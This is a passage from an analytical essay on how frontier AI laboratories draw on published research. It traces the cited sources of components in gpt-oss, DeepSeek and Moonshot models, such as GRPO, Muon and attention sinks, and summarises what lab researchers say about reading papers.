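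They compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score (150 for GPT-5). The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate one. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

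The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could examine gave the date of their tests. The researchers had to estimate the date for most of the sample. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Some of the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were. Papers that give dates may also be more careful in general, including in their choice of model. Either way, the typical paper tested a model that was behind the frontier. A separate study of 11,628 medical records in PubMed, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, also found a growing delay between a model's release and the publication of papers about it.

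Some researchers also tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on. An engineer who reads that a model failed a medical test may therefore be unable to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the researchers used the wrong settings.

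The scores in such papers are probably of little use to a frontier laboratory. Its staff can test their own newest model, including versions that outsiders have never seen, and they know its settings. The tests themselves may be more useful. If doctors write good diagnostic questions and try them on an old model, the laboratory can run the same questions on a new one. A paper may also describe a type of mistake that the laboratory had not thought to look for. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't claim that the papers' findings are wrong for newer models.

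The audit also leaves out papers that propose a technique without testing it on an applied task, so it gives no figure for the papers a laboratory would search for new training methods. A method can be valuable even if its inventors could test it only on a small or old model. The transformer, for example, was useful far beyond the models in the original paper. But many methods help less as computation grows, so a laboratory has good reason to doubt a result from a small model, and a reason to test it again.

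### What a better count would measure

To measure how far a laboratory builds on public research, researchers would have to start from a finished model instead of a list of papers and identify the methods used at every stage, from filtering the data to reinforcement learning. For each method, they would need to record when somebody first described it in public, and whether the laboratory learned of it from that description, from a new employee or through its own experiments. Without knowing the source, they could not tell a method the laboratory discovered independently from one it had borrowed.

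The count would also have to weight methods by how much computation they save, as the calculation for the invented Company A did. That calculation assumed that each method saves the same amount whatever else is in the model. This is often untrue, so the laboratory would need to test methods in combination as well as individually.

Measuring the value of reading would also require a record of the ideas that failed. A laboratory that adopted ten outside ideas after testing twenty gained a lot from its reading, while one that tested two thousand to find ten might have done nearly as well by trying variations of its own. Both laboratories could still end up with identical models and published papers. The Carnegie Mellon survey of manufacturers came closer to measuring this than any of the AI studies, because managers reported whether their projects had used public research, though not how many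 outside ideas they had tried and dropped.

Most of these records are available only to the laboratories. When a developer publishes a detailed technical report on a model, outsiders can still do part of the work by matching each disclosed component to the earlier sources that the report cites.

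## Where the components of disclosed models came from

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, is the most interesting case for tracing a model's components through citations, because OpenAI normally keeps its designs secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot regularly release open-weight models and disclose more about their training.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, the larger of which has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

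Both models are transformers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. OpenAI kept this structure from Google's 2017 paper but changed almost everything inside it.

Before each block, the model rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, because values that grow or shrink from layer to layer make training unstable. The original transformer subtracted the average and then divided by the standard deviation. In 2019 two university researchers, Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich, proposed root mean square normalisation, which leaves out the subtraction:

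x̂ᵢ = gᵢ·xᵢ / √(mean of x²)

Here gᵢ is a learned constant. The original transformer also normalised after each block, and OpenAI moved this step to the front in GPT-2.

Attention on its own takes no account of word order. The block turns each token into a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. In 2021 Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, published rotary position encoding. It takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then

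(R_m q)·(R_n k) = q·(R_{n−m} k)

so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand in the text. A 2023 method called YaRN adjusts the rotations so that the model can handle longer texts, in this case up to 131,072 tokens. Bowen Peng and three colleagues developed it. They came from the open-source groups Nous Research and EleutherAI and the University of Geneva.

Each token also has a value, which is the information that attention passes on. While the model writes, it stores the keys and values of all previous tokens, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. The gpt-oss models have 64 sets of queries per layer, called heads, but only 8 sets of keys and values, so eight heads share each set. With 64 numbers per head, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers per token instead of 8,192. Noam Shazeer of Google had suggested a single shared set in 2019. Joshua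 Ainslie and colleagues at Google introduced the compromise of several shared sets, called grouped-query attention, in 2023. To save computation, every other layer of gpt-oss looks back only 128 tokens. OpenAI took this "banded" attention from its own GPT-3 and from a 2019 paper by its researcher Rewon Child and colleagues.

Ordinary attention weights have to add up to one, so a head must take in something even when no earlier token is relevant. Evan Miller called this a mistake in a July 2023 post on his personal website, and proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the formula. Two months later Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, at MIT, Meta and elsewhere, reported that trained models put their surplus attention on the first few tokens, which they called attention sinks. In gpt-oss each head has its own learned number b for this purpose:

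weight on token j = exp(z_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(z_k))

where z_j is the score for token j. Setting b to zero gives Miller's formula, and a very negative b gives ordinary attention.

The feed-forward blocks use a gated activation called SwiGLU, which Shazeer published in 2020. The block multiplies the input x by two different matrices, passes one result through a smooth threshold function, and multiplies the two results together number by number:

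output = W₃·[swish(W₁x) × (W₂x)], where swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z)

One half therefore controls how much of the other half gets through. Shazeer did not explain why this worked better than the alternatives. OpenAI calls its own version "unconventional" in a footnote, with a limit on extreme values and an extra connection around the block, and cites no source for either change.

Each feed-forward block is also a mixture of experts. In the larger model, a small router scores 128 experts for every token, sends the token to the four with the highest scores and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. About 4% of the model's parameters, or 5.1 billion, are active for each token. OpenAI cites a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues at Google for this design. OpenAI stores the experts' parameters in the MXFP4 format, which the Open Compute Project, a hardware industry consortium, published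 in 2023. Each parameter takes four bits and each group of 32 shares an eight-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. This lets the larger model fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The training software includes two more academic contributions. FlashAttention, by Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, computes attention in small blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory. Triton, which Philippe Tillet described in 2019 with co-authors at Harvard and IBM, is a programming language for writing such routines. Tillet also worked at OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to gpt-oss.

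Every source that OpenAI cites for the architecture and number format was public by the end of September 2023, almost two years before the release. The citation for rotary encoding is dated 2024, but this is the journal version of the 2021 paper. The model card fits two explanations. OpenAI may have had newer architectural ideas and left them out, or the architecture may have changed little in those two years because the company was making its gains in data and reinforcement learning.

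### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclose

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, solves the memory problem differently, using multi-head latent attention. This method compresses a token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, stores only that list, and reconstructs what each head needs from it. DeepSeek first described the method in May 2024 in its report on DeepSeek-V2. Moonshot later used a similar design for its trillion-parameter model, as it explains in *Kimi K2* (2025).

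DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which gives the model more to learn from the same text. It cites earlier work on this, including a 2020 paper by Weizhen Qi and colleagues at Microsoft and a 2024 paper from Meta.

DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model of January 2025, made its reinforcement learning algorithm famous. Epoch AI lists it, together with latent attention, as one of DeepSeek's own innovations. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works as follows:

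1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a score rᵢ.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).
4. It makes the tokens in answers with a positive A more likely and those in answers with a negative A less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

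Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The limit in the last step comes from PPO, an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017. PPO normally needs a second model to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation.

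DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an algorithm it had described in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. Months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, but did not publish the training method. DeepSeek could have learned from o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing, but it had already developed the algorithm it used for R1.

DeepSeek's more recent report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek kept the transformer, its own type of expert layer, multi-token prediction and GRPO, but designed a new attention mechanism that merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge the entries of every 4 tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries, and others merge those of every 128. DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of text, the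 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the stored memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. The new mechanism still uses rotary encoding, Shazeer's single shared set of keys and values, and a learned attention sink.

The way V4 connects its layers shows how much work a public idea can still need. A normal transformer adds each block's output to its input, x + F(x). In 2024 researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published hyper-connections, which carry several parallel copies of this running total and learn how to mix them:

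X_{l+1} = B·X_l + C·F(A·X_l)

DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Each layer applies the matrix B to the running total, so even a 10% amplification per layer would compound to more than 300-fold over V4's 61 layers. DeepSeek therefore forced every entry of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so that the mixing only averages the copies and can't amplify them. The company published this version as *mHC* (2025) before using it in V4, and says that careful engineering limited the extra time in the main training pipeline to 6.7%.

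### Muon, from a personal website to trillion-parameter models

An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. It starts from the gradient, which measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter. For years the standard choice was AdamW, which sets a separate step size for every parameter. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg published it in 2017.

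Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, proposed to treat each matrix of parameters as a whole. Muon keeps a running sum of recent gradients, M. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of each one, its singular values. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest and would dominate the update. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which has the same directions but gives all of them a strength of 1. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon repeats a cheap approximation a few times:

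M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each repetition turns a singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵ and leaves the directions alone.

Keller Jordan posted the Muon optimizer on his personal website in late 2024. The evidence for it came from "speedruns", public contests to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible. Muon improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35.

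Moonshot tried Muon on larger models and published the results in February 2025 as *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training*. It added weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, and changed the size of the updates. When all the singular values of an A × B matrix are 1, the typical size of its entries (their root mean square) is 1/√max(A, B), so the updates get smaller as matrices get larger. Moonshot multiplied them by 0.2·√max(A, B), which makes the typical size 0.2 for every matrix, roughly the same as in AdamW. According to PyTorch's documentation, Muon can then use the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. A company can therefore switch optimisers without repeating all of its tuning experiments. Jordan and colleagues link to an article on why Moonshot chose Muon, written by Jianlin Su, the inventor of rotary encoding, who was by then at Moonshot.

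Muon caused a new problem at a larger scale. In a medium-sized test run for Kimi K2, attention scores rose above 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解* (2025), a Chinese-language commentary on Moonshot's report. Scores of that size can make training unstable. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), another commentary, explains that the usual remedy of capping the scores was not enough because the queries and keys used to compute them kept growing.

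Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, changes the parameters themselves. After each training step, the program checks the highest score S that each head produced. If a head's S is above a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the program multiplies the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys by √(τ/S). For example, if S is 400, the program halves both matrices, which reduces that score to 100.

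Latent attention made it harder to clip individual heads, because all heads share the part of the key that carries the rotary encoding. Shrinking that part for one head would affect the others. According to the documentation for *MuonClip*, a public implementation, the program leaves the shared part unchanged and applies the whole factor τ/S to the corresponding part of the head's own query. About 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and no head exceeded the threshold after that. Moonshot trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in error that can ruin a run.

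By July 2025, less than a year after Jordan's post, Muon had been used to train a model with a trillion parameters. Others soon adopted it, including the American company Arcee, which used it to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). PyTorch now includes Muon and offers the scaling rules of Jordan, Moonshot and Jeremy Bernstein, one of Jordan's co-authors, as options. An engineer can therefore select Moonshot's version with one setting, without having read the paper.

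DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4, with its own changes. The usual constants in Muon's approximation, a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, make small singular values grow by a factor of about 3.4 per step, but the values don't settle at 1, since a value of exactly 1 becomes 0.70 at the next step. DeepSeek uses these constants for eight steps and then switches to 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for two more. With the second set, a value of 1 stays at 1 and nearby values move closer to it. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip, because V4's attention design allowed it to normalise queries and keys directly.

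Muon also needed new software. AdamW updates each parameter separately, so a matrix can be split across many machines, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek assigned complete matrices to machines so that each had a similar amount of work, which used less than 10% extra memory for the ordinary layers.

Researchers are still finding side effects of Muon, such as the one reported in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (October 2026). DeepSeek-V4 happens to assign tokens to experts by a fixed rule in its first three layers, so it has no learned router to balance there.

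Jordan's post was public, but Moonshot and DeepSeek both had to do a good deal of research before they could use Muon at the scale they wanted, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. Each company's version of the method therefore came only partly from outside.

### A count by type of institution

The table lists the methods for which these reports cite a source, excluding general programming tools such as Triton. The methods in the first twelve rows are in gpt-oss, and the other six come from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Each date is when the earliest cited source first became public, except that GRPO is dated to *DeepSeekMath* because DeepSeek's V4 report cites a later source. Papers that students wrote as interns count as the host company's.

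| Component | What it does | First public source | Date | Type of institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Combines attention and feed-forward blocks | *Attention Is All You Need* | 2017 | Company (Google) |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few sub-networks per token | Shazeer and colleagues | 2017 | Company (Google) |
| Root mean square normalisation | Keeps values at a stable size | Zhang and Sennrich | 2019 | University |
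| Normalisation before each block | Makes deep networks easier to train | GPT-2 paper | 2019 | Company (OpenAI) |
| Banded attention | Limits some layers to recent tokens | Child and colleagues | 2019 | Company (OpenAI) |
| Gated activation (SwiGLU) | Controls what passes through a feed-forward block | Shazeer | 2020 | Company (Google) |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the distance between tokens | Su and colleagues | 2021 | Company (Zhuiyi) |
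| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | Dao and colleagues | 2022 | University |
| Grouped-query attention | Reduces the keys and values to store | Ainslie and colleagues | 2023 | Company (Google) |
| Attention sink | Lets a head ignore all tokens | Miller | 2023 | Independent |
| YaRN | Extends the model to longer texts | Peng and colleagues | 2023 | Mixed |
| MXFP4 | Stores parameters in about four bits | Open Compute Project | 2023 | Company (consortium) |
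| AdamW | Optimiser with a step size for each parameter | Loshchilov and Hutter | 2017 | University |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict further ahead | Qi and colleagues | 2020 | Company (Microsoft) |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning from groups of answers | *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | Company (DeepSeek) |
| Latent attention | Compresses stored keys and values | DeepSeek-V2 report | 2024 | Company (DeepSeek) |
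| Hyper-connections | Carry several running totals between layers | ByteDance paper | 2024 | Company (ByteDance) |
| Muon | Optimiser that treats a matrix as a whole | Keller Jordan's website | 2024 | Independent |

Companies published 12 of the 18 methods, universities 3 and independent authors 2, and 1 has a mixed origin. Of the 12 methods in OpenAI's gpt-oss, 8 came from companies, 2 from universities and 1 from independent authors, and 1 has a mixed origin. OpenAI itself was the source of only 2 of these, and Google of 4. On this evidence, OpenAI relies heavily on research published by others, mostly other companies.

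The universities' share depends on how far back one traces each component. Researchers in Montreal and Bremen described attention for machine translation in 2014, three years before Google built a whole network around it. A team at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. GRPO belongs to a family of methods that Ronald Williams of Northeastern University introduced in 1992. If those three rows were credited to the earlier sources, companies would have nine and universities six. The transformer paper and *DeepSeekMath* also had student interns among their authors, and a stricter rule would count both papers as mixed.

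The count also weights every row equally, although the transformer contributed far more than most of the others. FlashAttention's contribution is hard to weigh because it reduces training time and memory, and measures of algorithmic progress may not capture those reductions.

The dates may be more informative than the totals. Google's most recent entry is from 2023 and OpenAI's is from 2019. All four entries from 2024 come from Chinese companies or from Jordan's group, and Anthropic has none. One would expect this pattern if the leading American laboratories had stopped publishing their best methods. But the sample exaggerates it, because the newer entries come mainly from DeepSeek's reports, and DeepSeek uses its own inventions.

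### What citations can't establish

These reports give much more detail about architecture than about anything else. OpenAI cites 17 works for the architecture and number format of gpt-oss and none for how it trained the models to reason. It says only that it used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, one of its closed models. It doesn't name the optimiser, and it describes the data as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

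DeepSeek is more open about algorithms but almost as vague about data. It names the broad categories of text in V4's training data and says that it filtered out mass-produced web pages, but this is too little detail for another company to reproduce the data. Companies usually disclose just as little about training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns to use tools. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi (2026), is a partial exception. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the software that runs the isolated virtual computers in which K3 was trained. But a rival would also need the tasks themselves and a reliable way to score the results.

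An open model may also be weaker than the best model its developer can build. *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5 just days after gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model only approached the accuracy of o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI already sold. A company that wants to release a model without helping its rivals would choose well-known parts. The high share of published components in gpt-oss is therefore probably an upper limit on the share in OpenAI's best models at the time, at least for architecture.

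Credit can also shift as an idea passes from one report to the next. For the attention sink, OpenAI cited Miller's post and Xiao's paper. *DeepSeek-V4* uses nearly the same formula but cites only OpenAI and Xiao, so anyone who traced the method from its citations alone would find a company and a mixed team but miss Miller, the independent author who posted first.

A citation also doesn't prove that the company got the idea from the paper. Miller and Xiao approached the same problem within two months of each other, and OpenAI's engineers could have noticed it too. OpenAI describes its learned term as "similar to" their work, which a team might write whether it had borrowed the idea or had found its own solution and looked up the literature afterwards.

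## What people in the laboratories say about reading research

The engineers who build a model should know which of its ideas came from papers and which they found themselves. Researchers have said a little in public about how they read, mostly on podcasts, but more formal interviews have concentrated on other subjects. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who used to. They had invited 182 people, so about one in seven agreed. They asked about the automation of AI research, how companies would respond, and the risks, so the results reveal little about reading habits.

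Podcast guests are an even less representative group. They tend to enjoy talking about their work, they can't discuss methods that their employer keeps secret, and their employer may hope to recruit some of the listeners. A guest's description of their own routine is fairly good evidence of what that person does, but weak evidence of what the whole laboratory does.

### Reading before and after joining a laboratory

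Sholto Douglas, then working on Google's Gemini models, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic appeared together on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024. Before Google hired him, Douglas was a management consultant who did his own AI research from 10 pm to 2 am almost every night. He obsessively read papers on language, computer vision and robotics, and noticed patterns across these fields that foreshadowed some of his later work. But he changed direction after reading a blog post on scaling by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He gave up methods specific to robotics and started trying to train large general models.

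Douglas read much less widely once he was at Google because the work filled his days. He could also ask Google's specialists in optimisation, chip design and training algorithms, who he said would happily teach him everything they knew. Some of what they taught him presumably came from papers, so he could have used published ideas without knowing their source. These specialists resemble the gatekeepers that Cohen and Levinthal described.

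Team size may matter too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the start-up Thinking Machines, remembers early OpenAI as rather like an academic group. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview with him, one to three people would work on a paper or blog post, guided by their own taste. The OpenAI team behind the reasoning models o1 and o3 later grew from about a dozen people to more than 300. Someone writing a paper has to know the related literature, while an engineer on a large product team can probably manage without it.

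Staff do still study some papers closely. By May 2025 Douglas had moved to Anthropic, and in a second Dwarkesh Podcast interview he went through DeepSeek's successive solutions to a problem with mixture-of-experts layers. The router in such a layer tends to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, which leaves some chips idle. DeepSeek first added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

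loss = prediction error + c·imbalance

Training then involves a trade-off between accuracy and balance, and the engineers have to find a good value for c. DeepSeek later replaced the penalty with an adjustable number added to each expert's score, which steers tokens towards underused experts. Douglas thought this was cleaner, and he admired how DeepSeek had worked within the limits of its hardware. So at least one Anthropic researcher knew a competitor's papers in detail, though he did not say whether Anthropic used anything from them.

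Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also regularly reads outside research and summarises it in a newsletter. He has covered a glove that records hand movements and a 2016 NASA paper on building industry in space. He says he finds it helpful to ask how an AI would use a paper. His interests are much broader than model training, so the newsletter is a poor guide to what Anthropic's training teams read.

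Some of what staff learn about other laboratories never appears in a paper. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. But rumours are unreliable, and he has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew how it trained reasoning models. The interviews contain much less about reading groups or internal summaries of new papers, which could show whether staff read research systematically.

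### Hiring the author

Douglas got into Google through questions he had posted online about training large models on Google's chips. James Bradbury, then an engineer there, had thought he knew everyone in the world who was asking such questions. He looked at Douglas's blog and got in touch. Bricken met Tristan Hume of Anthropic by chance at a conference and later sent him drafts of a paper on sparse networks, in which only a few units are active at a time. Anthropic was working on something closely related, and the drafts led to a job there.

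Douglas gave other examples. Andy Jones published a paper on scaling laws for board games, work that needed little computing power, and as Douglas understood it, Anthropic and OpenAI both immediately wanted to hire him. Jones went to Anthropic. Simon Boehm, also at Anthropic, had written what Douglas considered the best guide to making a common calculation run fast on a graphics chip. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, told Douglas that Chris Olah, one of Dean's most important hires, had come to him through an unsolicited email.

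These stories are partly second-hand, and people remember them because the hires worked out, whereas good papers that no laboratory noticed rarely produce such stories. They do show that a laboratory can value a publication as a sample of someone's work, whether or not anyone uses its method. Douglas praised Jones's paper for its engineering skill and its grasp of the most topical problem of the time, and did not mention anyone using the result.

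Noam Shazeer is a different case, because OpenAI was using his ideas long before it hired him. The mixture-of-experts layers and gated activation in gpt-oss come from his published work at Google. He left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026 (The Information, 2026). OpenAI could have kept using the published ideas for free, so it presumably wanted his unpublished knowledge or his future ideas.

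Highly cited academics are also more likely to leave for industry in general. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers. The analysis estimated that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with average citations who were ten years in. That comparison mixes the effects of citations and career stage, and it covers all of industry, so the figure for frontier laboratories could be quite different.

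### Why most papers go unused

The laboratories don't seem to be short of ideas. Douglas said in 2024 that many of his colleagues had long lists of things to try, and that the hard part was choosing among them with very imperfect information. Computing power was the main limit, and he guessed that the Gemini programme would move about five times as fast with ten times as much. Testing an idea from a paper therefore means leaving something else on the list untested.

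Papers also often report results from small models, and Douglas warned that changes that help small models can hurt large ones. A university that can afford only small models can't easily rule this out, so the laboratory has to pay for the large-scale test.

Even the best researchers have a low success rate. According to Douglas, Shazeer says that about 5% of his ideas work. If each idea had an independent 5% chance of working, a laboratory would have to test 14 ideas for an even chance of at least one success, and 59 for a 95% chance. An idea from a paper should have better odds because it has already worked once, though with different data, hardware and code.

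Colin Raffel, a university researcher who used to work at Google, has experimental evidence, which is better than anyone's recollections. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026), he describes a paper from five years earlier, in which he and his co-authors tested published improvements to the transformer in a new implementation. Most gave no benefit. The exceptions were mixture of experts and SwiGLU, a gated activation function, and Noam Shazeer had worked on both. The laboratories are therefore right to retest what they read. But the result is a poor argument against academic research in particular, because most of Shazeer's own ideas failed too, even though he had Google's resources.

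Raffel says that a method's success often depends on implementation details that look trivial. A method that fails in one company's code might work in another's, so a laboratory that tests each idea once will throw away some good ones.

Some company researchers distrust whole areas of the literature. Ashvin Nair worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before joining Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. In an interview for the podcast Latent Space, recorded at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, he argued that most reinforcement learning research from 2017 to 2022 had not led anywhere. The notes for the episode, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, give three reasons: researchers fitted their methods too closely to benchmarks, the methods had too many hidden settings to tune, and the field rewarded complicated ideas over simple ones that generalise.

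Nair has a doctorate in robotics from Berkeley and was criticising a field he knew well. He was also looking back as a member of a team that had succeeded with a simple approach, which makes the complicated alternatives easy to dismiss. And "most" allows for important exceptions, such as PPO from 2017, which DeepSeek's GRPO builds on.

People in the laboratories may also ignore papers because they are confident in internal results, although the evidence for this is mostly opinion. One reader of Shlegeris's post replied that employees who are sure they have the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it. Another wrote that people inside a laboratory can spend years on a direction before the company knows it works, and that this is far more informative than what people post on Twitter.

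Raffel wrote his post for students and colleagues who had heard from people in industry that academic work was irrelevant. He objects to the assumption that academic research ought to help companies at all. His laboratory deliberately avoided being useful to industry in much of its work, including a project to help scattered communities build powerful models together. He is defending his own profession, but if many academics choose subjects that companies don't need, the companies will use few of their papers, however good the papers are.

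### Why it can still pay to read

A method may be missing from a competitor's model for reasons unrelated to its quality. Douglas pointed out in 2025 that Meta had published a good paper on multi-token prediction but left the method out of its Llama models, while DeepSeek used it. He didn't know whether DeepSeek had simply been quicker to adopt it or Meta had found that it didn't help at scale.

Old failures can also become useful. Schulman thinks that Universe, an early OpenAI project that collected video games and web tasks for training AI, was the right idea about a decade too soon. Value functions, the estimates of expected score that PPO normally uses and GRPO omits, are out of fashion for training language models, but Schulman expects them to return as models take on longer tasks. He invented PPO, so he may be partial to value functions. If he is right, some papers that laboratories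 now have good reason to skip will become worth reading again.

### What inside information is worth

In 2026 Shlegeris estimated how much laboratory staff know that he doesn't. He compared having a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and all the private information that comes with it, with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months, including rumours. He guessed that he would value the two equally if n were about 2.5, judging information only by how much it helps him make AI go well. He says this is similar to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey.

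The estimate of two and a half months does not measure how long secrets last. Suppose a company has a recipe for mixing its training data that never gets out. An employee could learn it, but the crystal ball would never show it. If the recipe has no bearing on safety, it adds nothing to Shlegeris's n. But it might be the company's most valuable secret to someone building a rival model, and for that person n could be very large.

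Shlegeris ranks algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of inside knowledge for his purposes. He thinks none of the publicly known changes in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, matters for understanding alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. By that standard, the rotary encoding and expert layers in gpt-oss would hardly matter, although they were essential to building it. He would most like to know how companies carry out alignment training and deal with the problems that come up. Some staff told him that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risks, and others said it had made little difference.

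The figure also depends on the person. Shlegeris often talks to company researchers, so he would learn less from a job at a company than a professor without such contacts would. An employee can also run experiments, as another reader pointed out in reply to Redwood Research, and would learn more from running them than from being told the results. This matters even more in capability research, which depends heavily on know-how.

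### Searching the literature with AI

AI systems could help with the number of papers, since they can read far more than any person. Schulman says that when he has an idea, he sends a batch of questions to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, and has it search the literature. He finds this extremely useful. daily.dev's summary of the interview also lists the programming tools Cursor and Claude Code as part of his routine.

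In this routine, Schulman starts with an idea and can use the search to find out whether somebody has already tried it, and perhaps what went wrong. The search is less likely than Douglas's nightly reading across several fields to turn up a paper on something Schulman never thought to ask about. For reading to become systematic, an AI system would have to go through new papers without a particular question and pick out the few worth testing.

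Douglas argued in 2025 that machine-learning research suits AI agents because success is easy to measure by whether the model's error went down. Bricken expected people to launch a hundred agents at once, and checking their work to become the new bottleneck. He suggested giving more weight to a finding if 20 of the 100 agents reached it. But copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent researchers. Agents could greatly reduce the work of writing code for a published method, but testing the method on a large model would take as many chips as before.

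In October 2025, Pachocki said OpenAI expected to have AI with the research skills of an intern by September 2026 and of a full researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI has since said that it met the first of these targets by its own measurements. An AI intern could presumably review papers, but its general level of skill doesn't show how many of its ideas come from the literature and how many are variations on the company's own methods.

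Outsiders may find it hard to learn more. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep for internal use any models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. For simple literature search, however, a frontier laboratory may have little advantage over a smaller company or a university, because GPT-5 Pro was a commercial product and Schulman was using it at a company that competes with OpenAI.

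## Statistical estimates of what drives model performance

Outsiders can't see which methods a closed model uses, but they can usually find its benchmark scores, release date and developer, and sometimes an estimate of the computation used to train it. With data on enough models, researchers can use a regression to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. Others train old and new designs from scratch and compare them directly. Neither approach shows whether a method was public, so the results need some care when applied to published research.

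### 809 models and one equation

Mertens and colleagues assembled data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a leaderboard of open-weight models run by Hugging Face. The team added closed models from other sources and looked up by hand how much text each developer had trained on. It measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. Written out in full, the regression is:

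ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction, so the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 for a score of 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. Log-odds suit benchmarks because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. C is the training computation, which the team calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

The period effect δ_t represents shared progress. It has one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months, with the first set to zero. The company effect ν_j has one value for each of ten major developers, measured relative to a baseline group of small developers. The remainder ε covers everything else, including specialisation, fine-tuning choices, luck and errors in the data.

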